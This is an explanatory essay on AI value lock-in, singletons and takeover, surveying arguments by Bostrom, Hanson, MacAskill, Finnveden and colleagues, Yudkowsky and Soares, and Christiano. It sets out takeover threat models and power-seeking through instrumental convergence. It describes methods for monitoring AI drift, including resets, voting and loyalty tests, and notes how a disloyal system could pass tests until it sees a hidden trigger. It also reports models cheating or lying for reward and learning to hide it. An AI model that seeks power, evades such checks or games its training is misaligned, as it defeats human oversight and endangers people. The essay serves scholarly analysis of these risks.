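# Value lock-in and centralised control over the long-term future in arguments about AI risk

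## AI takeover, value lock-in and central control defined

Artificial intelligence may one day become so capable that AI systems, or the people who control them, could decide which values govern civilisation for a very long time. Some philosophers and AI researchers consider this one of the technology's gravest dangers, because a mistake made this century might never be corrected. Their critics, most prominently the economist Robin Hanson, reply that descendants have always developed their own values. In their view, trying to stop artificial minds from doing the same is itself an attempt to fix the future's values, and would require a great deal of central power to succeed.

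Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and judged it more likely than not that life from Earth would end up in one. In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who shared a blog with him, argued over whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it overpowered everybody else. Hanson recalled how he got started in the subject in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Two books then introduced these ideas to general readers. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, treated getting stuck in a bad future, like extinction, as a way for humanity to lose its potential, and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) had a chapter on value lock-in. On the day MacAskill's book came out, Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*,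 objected that its remedies were more dangerous than MacAskill realised. Hanson broadened his criticism the next year, when chatbots had made AI a public worry, in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) and two magazine essays, Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) and Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responded in 2024 in a series of ten essays, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, one of which, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, is entirely about Hanson's critique. Since 2025 more of the writing has been about people using AI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, studied how a small group could do this, and MacAskill asked in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) how long the effects might last.

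### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. This definition follows *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a long study of whether values could be made permanent. The definition does not require consciousness or superhuman intelligence, and the three authors think their argument does not need superhuman intelligence either. Other writers do rely on an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Hanson calls the most sudden version, in which a single system races ahead of the whole world, "foom".

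Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend, and a system is misaligned when they do not match. Hanson uses the word more broadly and more scornfully. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he takes the demand for aligned AI to be a demand for minds that forever do exactly what we would have wanted. He then applies the same standard to people and says that our human descendants, with their different cultures, will be "unaligned" too. He is describing a difference in values between generations, whereas engineers usually use the term for a product that does not do what its maker intended.

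Value drift is the usual term for a change in the values of a person, AI system, institution or society that the earlier holders did not choose. A related term, values on reflection, refers to what an agent would value after learning more and thinking longer in a way it endorses. It can be hard to tell from outside whether a change in values came from drift or reflection. For example, a society that gives up its grandparents' religion may have drifted or may have thought the matter through, and the grandparents and grandchildren will probably disagree about which.

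A dominant institution is a body with uncontested military and economic power over civilisation. The best-known version is Bostrom's "singleton", which can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. Bostrom also applies the term to a world with no ruler in which every advanced culture has come to accept the same basic values. That case does not fit the ordinary notion of central control well, which is a reason to treat who holds power and which values prevail as separate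 questions.

Two more terms appear mostly in the critics' arguments. Othering is marking a group as dangerously different in order to justify suspicion, exclusion or domination. Hanson accuses people who fear AI of doing this to artificial minds. Artificial successors are AI systems that inherit control of civilisation from humans, whether by takeover or by consent. Hanson prefers the term "descendants", which is not neutral.

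### Takeover, concentrated power and permanent values

AI takeover, value lock-in and central control can happen separately, but writers on AI risk often combine them into a single catastrophe in which a machine takes over the world and imposes its goals on it forever.

AI takeover happens when AI systems gain decisive power over the world against the will of humans. It need not lock in anyone's values. In his April 2023 essay for Quillette, Hanson describes a "grabby" revolution in which a coalition of many AIs, with allies, seizes most property and leaves most humans dead or starving. The victors need to agree only on the seizure. Hanson adds that whoever starts such a revolution should fear a later one that targets them. Humans would have lost control completely, but the values of those in power would keep changing with each new coalition.

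Power concentration happens when a small group of people gains largely unchecked power over everyone else. For example, a head of government might use obedient military AI to subdue first a country and then the world. This would not be an AI takeover, because the AI systems would be following orders. It might not lock in values either. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill grants that a world dictator might later cede power, or reflect at length and change course, though he does not expect this. A dictator has reason to entrench himself and can avoid ever hearing an opposing argument, so MacAskill thinks dictatorship makes a permanent outcome more likely but not certain.

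Value lock-in can happen without a rebellion or a tyrant. In MacAskill's example, if people can choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and eventually those of their own children, each generation may give its successors the moral views of the day. If moral progress depends on young people forming their opinions fairly freely, it would then stop, even though nobody had seized power. Hanson describes another route, in which long competition among many independent parties in a stable environment might select the "fittest" values and leave them in place. He complains that MacAskill's book confuses this process with conquest by an immortal power. The complaint is fair, because measures against conquest would do little to stop selection, and vice versa.

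Gradual disempowerment falls between these cases. Humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. Hanson describes a mild form in Quillette. If AIs are more patient or productive than people, or better protected from theft, their share of the world's wealth grows under ordinary property law until humans live in comfort but no longer run things. He is less troubled by this than the critics he mentions, who find it unacceptable even if the AIs earned their position by the rules that now decide which humans are in charge.

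Distinguishing these outcomes matters in practice because preventing one can make another more likely. Reliable alignment would remove the main route to AI takeover, but it would also give a would-be dictator AI soldiers and officials who never mutiny. Finnveden and colleagues observe that coups have often succeeded because a regime's own supporters launched them or stood aside, and that a regime staffed by loyal AI would no longer face that danger. Deliberate value lock-in depends on alignment even more heavily, since it requires AI systems that keep to a chosen goal for a very long time.

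### What counts as lock-in

Writers define lock-in in different ways, so they disagree about which futures count as lock-in. Ord defines it by whether change is possible. As Finnveden and colleagues quote him, lock-in occurs when key aspects of civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". The EA Forum entry *Value lock-in*, written by members of the effective altruism movement, similarly says that the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". MacAskill's 2022 definition is based on duration. *What is Lock-In?*, a literature survey for the organisation Formation Research, summarises it as one ideology, value system or set of ideologies taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time.

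Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if, before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out and, after it, only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. Suppose ten kinds of world order each have a one-in-ten chance of prevailing in the long run, and after a war or treaty two of them share 95 per cent of the probability. The war or treaty was a lock-in event, even if the world takes centuries to reach either outcome. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations, while still having to treat the weather and the genes of future people as chance.

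Global value lock-in is the special case in which the uncertain feature is the values of powerful actors. Before lock-in, many different values might end up guiding these actors. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much narrower range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. Lock-in that eventually ends, for instance when another civilisation arrives from space, still counts under this definition if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a large difference to how good the future is.

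The paper argues that Ord's simpler test, whether something is "almost impossible to change", has no clear meaning until someone specifies who might make the change and what options they have. Suppose AI systems that enforce a constitution could repeal it at any time, but their makers built them never to want to. The constitution is easy to change, and so not locked in, if these systems count among those able to change it, but almost impossible to change if only the citizens count. A forecaster can predict that the constitution will almost certainly stand without settling who counts.

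MacAskill now shares this view. He argues in Forethought that a test of impossibility misses the cases he cares about most, in which the people in power could change their minds but never do. He is now almost as critical of his own earlier test, persistence. A loose version of it covers too much. Formation Research adopts such a definition and accepts that it makes the Great Wall of China a lock-in, though an uninteresting one. A strict version leaves out a society trapped in an endless cycle of boom and bust. The test also misses turning points. If either the United States or China became the sole great power after superintelligence arrived, the winner's system of government might change beyond recognition over the centuries, but which country won could still have shaped everything that followed.

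The definition that MacAskill now prefers has a weakness, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current best guess about society from the settled state of a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but, after long reflection, is unlikely to. Uncertainty has fallen sharply in both cases, but most people would call the first a disaster and might call the second wisdom. Finnveden and colleagues partly address this by describing institutions that are stable against everything except certain approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This helps, but people can still disagree about which sources to approve. Someone has to decide whose votes count, and whether changes in the views of artificial minds count as reflection or as drift.

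The definition is also vague. "Notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp boundary, so there is no clear line between lock-in and the ordinary way early events affect later ones, as MacAskill accepts. This vagueness seems tolerable as long as the definition is only about values. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, says that both the dominance of an ideology and who is in power can be locked in, which brings back the confusion between rulers and values. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any person or regime. In the sense that fits most of the dispute, value lock-in is an event after which one set of values, or a much narrower range of values than before, governs civilisation for an extremely long time.

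### Feasible, likely, bad

Whether such an event could happen, whether it will, and whether it would be bad are separate questions, but people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about whether lock-in is feasible, and it shows little about how likely lock-in is. It argues that digital minds, which need not age and can be copied without error, would allow institutions to pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. The argument assumes that AGI exists and that enough of the world's economic and military power supports the project. It also acknowledges that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goal its own founders could not later revise.

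They do give one general reason to move from "could" to "will". If a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves, it will almost surely enter one eventually. With an annual chance p, the probability of avoiding such a state for n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in ten thousand a year, a society has about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years and less than a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding it for 100,000 years. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the annual chance never dwindles towards zero and that the state is permanent, and the critics dispute the second assumption. It also doesn't show which values would win or whether this would happen this century.

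MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that events within present lifetimes will affect the future for about as long as extinction would. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely its possible outcomes differ in worth) will shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of the reduction will come from causes other than extinction or the loss of human control to AI. The figure is his personal judgement and is not based on a model. Hanson doubts the forecast. He sees little reason to expect that one power will dominate, and he does not think immortality keeps a mind's values stable.

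Whether lock-in would be bad depends on what becomes permanent and how. *What is Lock-In?* sets out Ord's three kinds of irreversible dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes a world that everyone else rejects. In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants the result, but the structure of society keeps people from coordinating to change it. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have but are mistaken, because it falls far short of what they could have had. This last kind is the hardest to guard against because no one living in it objects to it. It is also the reason to be cautious about making even admirable values permanent, since an earlier age that locked in its own morality might have kept slavery.

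Yet hardly anyone in the debate wants to leave everything open. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that basic human rights might be worth securing permanently, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from being locked in later. In his book, MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to do so might itself end up stopping values from changing.

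## The case that AI could keep one set of values in force for millions of years

So far, anyone who wanted to hold a society to one set of values has had to rely on rulers who die, officials with their own ambitions, and written rules that become harder to apply as the world changes. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would remove these weaknesses by letting an institution store a complete record of its values, build AI systems that pursue them, keep those systems from drifting, and use its power to survive rivals and disasters.

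The argument assumes that AGI exists (though the technology for making it stable might come later), that alignment is solvable, and that the institution can defend itself with the backing of a large majority of the world's economic and military power. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that this last requirement is stricter than necessary. Values might stop changing without any central effort in a world that had invented every major technology, where people no longer died of old age and anyone could easily align AI with any goal, provided that no goal made an AI system better at gaining power than the others.

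### Storing values and building minds to pursue them

Written rules can't cover every case that later arises. The Bible is a long text, but nobody can now establish what its writers would have thought about a moral problem that a later technology created. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, perhaps through whole-brain emulation, which runs a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Later officials could question the copy about any new case. Or the institution might build an AI judge that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the founders and held enough data about them to predict their answers. It could preserve almost any values, such as that decisions stay democratic, that nobody uses certain weapons, that people revere a particular religion, or that some group always gets what it would have wanted. A few values could not be made permanent without contradiction,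 such as the wish that nothing should ever become permanent.

The next step is to build AI systems that act on the stored values. Emulated people would still have human selfishness, since two copies of one person might each care most about their own happiness and come into conflict. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect purpose-built AI to work better. They accept that nobody yet knows how to align it reliably, but argue that lock-in requires solving only an easy version of the problem. An institution that could ban rival AI systems would not need its own to be fast or cheap, so its engineers could spend decades studying each one. The AI's values would also not have to match the founders' exactly. A founder might well prefer an AI that mostly shares his values and never needs a successor over a long line of human heirs who each change something.

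If alignment proves impossible or comes too late, the three authors think misaligned AI systems would more likely end up ruling the world than leave it as it was, unless people agree not to build them.

### Copies, votes and shared causes of failure

A stored mind is a long string of bits, and hardware sometimes flips one. The remedy is to keep several copies, compare them at regular intervals and reset them all to the majority version. Suppose each copy of a bit fails independently with probability 0.001 between checks. With five copies, the majority is wrong only if at least three fail between the same two checks. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million. With 11 copies, at least six must fail. There are 462 ways to pick six, so the probability falls to about 462 × 0.001⁶, or about 5 in 10¹⁶.

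The additional copies matter over long periods. Daily checks over a million years add up to about 365 million, and a majority of five copies would go wrong in three or four of them on average. With 11 copies, the chance of even one such failure over the whole period is about one in six million.

Ordinary hardware is much more reliable than this. In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden estimated how much redundancy would keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. He used a rough failure rate for computer memory, which gives each bit about a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day. An unprotected bit would have only a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting the billion years. Three copies of each bit would still leave a million or more errors, but five would give a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors. Storing all five copies at each of five sites, to guard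 against earthquakes or careless staff, would take 25 times the original storage. One reader wondered whether so much redundancy would weaken a civilisation that had to compete with others. Finnveden replied that it would if all data needed this protection, but not if only a few crucial files did, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. The scheme assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old machines.

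The calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance between checks that something corrupts every copy at once, such as a fault in the program that compares them.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, independent failures only | The same, with the shared cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 4 in a million |
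| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 11 | 5 in 10¹⁶ | 1 in a million |

Adding copies beyond the fifth barely reduces the chance of failure. The system with 11 copies is about two billion times more likely to fail than in the first calculation, and the only way to improve it is to remove the shared cause of failure.

Finnveden and colleagues accept this. They consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, such as a meteor destroying a computer and everything on it. They propose spreading copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Distance protects against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a flaw in software that every site runs or a mistaken belief that every copy has learnt. Finnveden and colleagues call the case for preserving information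 "solid", which seems right for the stored data, but it doesn't follow that the minds stored there will keep the same values once they start work.

### Checks on drift

An AI system that does anything useful has to learn, and learning may change its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can shift them, and AGI might be similar. If its goals were instead stored in a separate file that learning did not change, the institution could protect that file in the way just described. A goal also depends on concepts, so if the system's understanding of "democracy" or "harm" changes, the goal may change with it. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumes that individual systems may sometimes drift and looks for ways to stop the institution from drifting with them.

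The simplest check is to reset a system often to a state that testers have thoroughly examined. This works for routine jobs, but a system doing research has to build up knowledge over months. In that case, the institution could require each new insight or design to be approved by copies of the same system that have spent much less time on the subject. These supervisors can block disastrous proposals, even if they don't know which proposal is best.

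For difficult decisions, the institution could start up an unaltered copy of the original judge, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But after 10,000 years the judge would have a great deal to catch up on, and whoever chose what to mention first could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them debate how to brief the next ones. If the rulings vary with the order in which copies heard the arguments, something has probably gone wrong.

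Drift should also be detectable when a less-informed copy hears an honest summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and is certain that the reasoning breaks a rule. This test can give false alarms, because a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible. A medieval bishop told that his successors allow lending at interest would be sure that they had strayed, though they might attribute the change to a better understanding of economics. An institution that always sided with the bishop would be stable but unable to learn.

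Testers could also place a system in simulated crises to see whether it stays loyal. They should be at least as capable as the system, so that they notice any clue that would reveal the test. But they cannot simulate every situation. A disloyal system might behave perfectly until it sees a signal that it can easily recognise but its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would have to either supervise the system closely whenever something that unusual appeared or read its intentions directly from its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AGI transparent enough for this.

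Another check is to put a question to many copies with slightly different backgrounds and accept the majority answer. Voting works well against random drift, but it fails against a bias that the copies share. Suppose 101 copies consider a misleading argument. If each independently has a 40 per cent chance of falling for it, the majority goes wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. Raising that chance to 60 per cent makes the majority go wrong about 98 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single copy. If all the copies reason in exactly the same way, they all give the same answer and the vote adds nothing. Resetting the copies to the original doesn't help either, because the original has the same weakness.

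A reader raised a case like this in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. In the example, a civilisation has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AI systems finds an argument for a new design that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that keeps them from seeing this, so they approve the design. The civilisation now pursues something its founders never intended, even though nobody has rebelled and no file has changed. A reply in the same discussion largely accepted the point. If a civilisation goes on thinking about its values, it is still unclear how reliable that thinking would be, although reviewing arguments under many different conditions would help.

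The most drastic safeguard is to forbid some lines of thought. If an argument keeps destabilising the AI systems exposed to it, the institution could choose a safe but mediocre course of action, train weaker AI systems to recognise the argument, and make sure nobody encounters it again. It could also halt philosophy altogether, or even all technological and social change. Values that make no sense on close examination could then survive because nobody would examine them. The same reader doubted that anyone could build a reliable filter for bad reasoning, and pointed out that new technology often raises philosophical questions, so halting philosophy without also halting technology may be difficult. The reader thought feasibility mattered less than what would be lost, since few founders would want to lock in values if the only way to do so sacrificed 99 per cent of what the future could be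 worth.

Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this step, and of alignment, than of the rest of their argument. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. Their judgement is reasonable for an institution that accepts stagnation, but much harder to support for one that wants to keep learning, because learning exposes all its AI systems to the same misleading arguments. The checks also involve resetting, deceiving and interrogating AI systems. Doing this to human minds would be monstrous, and AI systems might matter morally too. Finnveden and colleagues think it may be possible to design AI systems that the checks would not harm, but an unscrupulous founder might not bother to do so.

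### Surviving rivals and disasters

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if the institution keeps its values and already dominates the world, it could build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than any opponents could, and use them to watch everyone who might threaten it. How a power might reach that position is a separate question. The institution may need to prevent only a few things, chiefly others building weapons of mass destruction, a rival reaching similar strength, and unauthorised settlement of space beyond its reach. It might have to do more if its own AI systems were unstable when exposed to certain ideas, or inferior to designs that someone else could invent.

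Natural disasters seem a smaller danger. Most global disasters threaten people by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years, but machines with another source of energy could keep running. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, so an institution would have to leave to last longer. This limits the option of stagnation, since a society that halts technological progress too early could never leave. Alien civilisations are the main exception, because they might already be stronger than the institution when they meet it, but according to the paper such a meeting is unlikely for billions of years.

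The three authors are especially confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, which would be compatible with complete stagnation. Over billions or trillions of years, they worry about aliens, the technology that space travel requires, and physical events that a young science has not foreseen. Leaving aliens aside, they still think a society that is stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. They are more confident that the probability of its being possible should be put at 20 per cent or higher. None of these figures is a forecast that anyone will build such a society.

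### Why anyone would want it

Some rulers would want their regime to last forever, but a permanent institution could also appeal to people who have no wish to be tyrants. Finnveden and colleagues point out that almost any group with a view about what the future should be like has some reason to keep it that way. Libertarians, for example, might want permanent limits on interference with people's freedom. People with no fixed idea of a good future might still want to protect the conditions in which later generations could work one out. Most people would be glad to permanently prevent anything that would ruin civilisation if it happened even once, such as a war with sufficiently destructive weapons.

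The paper considers disagreement the main obstacle, more serious than expense. A rich society could afford a great deal of stability while everyone on Earth lived in comfort. Getting rival powers to agree is harder, but AI might help with that too. Two governments that don't trust each other to keep a bargain could jointly build AI systems whose goal was to uphold it, and then arm them.

Self-interest might be enough to start this process. AGI could think and invent far faster than people do, and if wars and revolutions sped up to match, a person might live through many centuries' worth of upheaval. People who merely wanted to reach old age safely would need much more stable institutions than they have now. Once they had set up central enforcement of treaties and constant vetting of AI systems, making the arrangement last thousands of years longer might take little extra effort.

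Most of these motives are reasons to make only a few things permanent, such as a ban on certain weapons or a guarantee of basic freedoms. Someone can want to make nuclear war impossible without wanting everyone to share a religion. But enforcing a ban forever requires many of the same tools as enforcing a creed forever, and whoever later controls those tools may want to use them to impose a creed.

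### How yearly chances add up

Even if such an institution is unlikely to arise in any given year, the chance of one arising is greater over longer periods. If a society had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering a permanent state (which mathematicians call an absorbing state), for example, the probability that it would do so within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Nobody has measured the real yearly chance.

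The yearly chance of entering a permanent state is unlikely to stay constant. Apart from the chance of extinction, it must have been close to zero before anyone had the technology, and it could rise sharply when AGI arrives. It could then fall if people set up good safeguards or spread so far through space that no single power could control them all. Whether a permanent state is eventually inevitable depends on how fast the yearly chance falls. If it starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century, the chance of ever entering a permanent state is only about 13 per cent. If it instead falls to 1 in 2,000 after 1,000 years and 1 in 3,000 after 2,000, and keeps falling at that slower pace, a permanent state is still inevitable. The probability of having entered one is 50 per cent after 1,000 years and 99.9 per cent after a million.

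A footnote in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a collection that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, gives the general rule for how long a society might stay in one state. If the yearly chances of change add up to a finite total over all future time, there is some chance that the change never happens. That requires the yearly chance to eventually fall faster than 1/t, where t is the number of years. The same rule applies to entering a permanent state. The argument from yearly chances therefore works only if the chance stays up or falls slowly, which the passage of time alone doesn't guarantee.

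*AGI and Lock-in* partly answers this by arguing that if permanent states ever become very unlikely and stay that way, something about society must already have become stable. That is true, but a world that had made dictatorship permanently unlikely would have settled one thing about its future and might leave nearly everything else open. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that some features of society will eventually become fixed, but much weaker reason to expect that one narrow set of values will be among them.

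The other assumption is that a locked-in state never ends. *Until the stars burn out*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies similar arithmetic to the chance that it does. If a state has a constant yearly chance k of ending, it lasts about 1/k years on average, so a chance of one in a million gives it about a million years. It might end because of a catastrophe that even a superintelligent AI could not predict, or because the AI found a better way to achieve its goals. The essay's guess is that k lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, with only 50 per cent confidence in that range. At 1 in 100,000, a state would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years, and would rarely qualify as lock-in by the standard of Finnveden and colleagues. At 1 in a trillion, it would almost certainly qualify. A constant rate is unrealistic here too. The essay's forecast is that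 k will be high while an AI still has competitors on Earth, fall as the AI expands unopposed, and rise again when it meets other civilisations.

If a society has a small chance of leaving a stable state, the first group to lock in its values would not decide the whole future. With a 0.1 per cent chance each year of entering some very stable state and a one-in-a-million chance each year of leaving it, a society would still spend about 99.9 per cent of its time in such states. But it would pass through one after another, perhaps with different values each time.

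### MacAskill's seven mechanisms

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's essay for Forethought, argues against the view that the effects of anything people do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will eventually fade. MacAskill compares history's turbulence to the motion of a roulette ball, which is unpredictable until the ball settles in a slot. He describes seven developments that could end this turbulence. Four would give people more control over what comes after them, and three would reduce the disruptions that upset their plans.

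He begins with institutions run by AGI and largely follows Finnveden and colleagues. He adds that lock-in need not start with a world power. A single country could lock in its own constitution this way and later come to dominate, or two countries could sign a treaty and align all their military and police AI systems with it. Each of the two countries would need a way to verify that the other's systems were aligned with the treaty.

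Immortality could keep the same people in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Ending ageing through medicine might have a similar effect. Immortality preserves rulers more directly than it preserves their values, and Hanson doubts that a mind keeps its values merely because it doesn't die.

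Rulers could also shape later generations by designing new beings, most of whom would probably be AI systems. A dictator who could design his subjects to approve of him would not need to spy on them. People might redesign themselves too. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a community might press its members to adopt a permanent hatred of some forbidden view. Some changes would resist reversal, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher combined with a desire to keep that desire.

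New inventions have often overturned the existing order, but they would become rarer as technology neared its limits. Better forecasting would help leaders avoid mistakes and prepare for floods or epidemics. A global concentration of power would also end competition between countries, another cause of change. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would probably be worse than an average person given the same power, because people who seek such positions are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

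The last mechanism does not require a dominant power. If defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, borders may stop moving. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not for star systems, since an attacker would have to cross many light years in full view of a defender with time to prepare. Whoever claimed the stars first, or bought them at auction, might then keep them indefinitely. MacAskill notes that fixed borders would not be lock-in by themselves, because ideas could still spread across them.

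These developments could matter before they are complete. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period is twice as long as the last, 17 of them add up to more than a million years. Leaders with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period would have about a 17 per cent chance of surviving all 17, while leaders with a 99 per cent chance would have about an 84 per cent chance. Both would still fall eventually if the risk stayed constant, so to have a real chance of lasting forever, they would need it to shrink from one period to the next. If the risk began at 10 per cent and halved each time, they would have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power.

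### A third less variance

MacAskill thinks much of this could happen soon. He cites forecasts on Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of AGI at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100, and he thinks AGI would more likely than not lead to explosive growth in technology and industry. One country or alliance could then pull far ahead of the rest. Its leaders would have urgent reasons to tighten their control while dangerous inventions were appearing quickly, and they would gain more from staying in power if they could live indefinitely.

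His estimate, in the essay for Forethought, that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value comes without a definition of the term, but "expected variance" has a natural statistical meaning. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean. Let V be the value of the long-run future. By 2100 people will know how the century went, and the variance that remains will depend on what happened. The expected variance is the average of these remaining variances, weighted by how probable each course of events is today. MacAskill's estimate can then be written as

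E[Var(V | events up to 2100)] ≈ ⅔ Var(V).

Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, so the variance of its value is 2,500. If this century's events changed the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in either direction, the variance would fall by about a third, to about 1,660. The century would have had a large influence on the outcome but would not have settled it.

MacAskill expects human extinction and disempowerment by AI to account for less than half of the reduction, partly because he doesn't think extinction would necessarily leave the universe empty. He estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species on Earth would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, and about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would otherwise settle this region of space. AI systems that took over would probably build a civilisation of their own.

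The larger reason is that MacAskill expects futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in value. He puts the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century at more than 80 per cent, but expects the future after that to be worth less than 10 per cent of the best one possible. Suppose, as a simple model, that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, followed by a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and a 90 per cent chance of one worth nothing. Learning whether humanity survived would then remove only about 2 per cent of the variance, because nearly all the uncertainty is about what the survivors do. If every surviving future were instead worth exactly 10, learning this would remove all the variance. Someone who thinks that most futures under human control would be about equally good should therefore reject this part of MacAskill's estimate, even if they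 accept all seven mechanisms.

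## The case that AI systems or a few people could gain control

The argument that AI could keep one set of values in force for millions of years assumes that an institution already dominates the world. Few people would willingly give anyone that position, but writers on AI risk describe three ways humanity could lose control anyway. AI systems with their own goals might take over, a few people might seize power with the help of obedient AI, or people might gradually lose influence over an economy and a state that no longer depend on them.

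### Takeover by misaligned AI

The bleakest version of the takeover argument comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if any developer builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's, the result will be human extinction. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, a shorter introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, reach the same conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

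1. AI will not stop improving at the human level, so developers will eventually build systems far more capable than any person.
2. These systems will pursue goals persistently, because that is what makes them useful.
3. With anything like current training methods, their goals will differ from the ones their makers intended.
4. Power helps with almost any goal, so such systems will try to gain it and to keep people from interfering.
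5. Systems so much more capable than people would succeed.

The conclusion is an AI takeover, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect nobody to survive.

Bensinger and colleagues argue that progress won't stop at the human level, citing the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it far easier to practise than politics or war. The example shows that AI may stay near human level in a field only briefly, but not that this will happen in every field.

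On this argument, an AI system could seek power without hating anyone or enjoying ruling. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems would prove more of them if it had more computers and if nobody switched it off or changed its goal. The same is true of nearly any other goal, a pattern that philosophers call instrumental convergence. People would be in the way because they use land and energy that the system could use, and because they might try to stop it.

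Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have the wrong goals because engineers do not write goals into modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same scores. The book compares this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants. A taste for sugar helped them when sweet food was scarce and nourishing, but people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners that have no calories. An AI system might likewise behave well throughout training and then act very differently once it had options its trainers never tested.

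Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, sees signs of this already. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a transcript of three public lectures, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes more careful development will make it much lower, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. He also says any such figure is an opinion, because no forecasting model or set of past cases can supply one.

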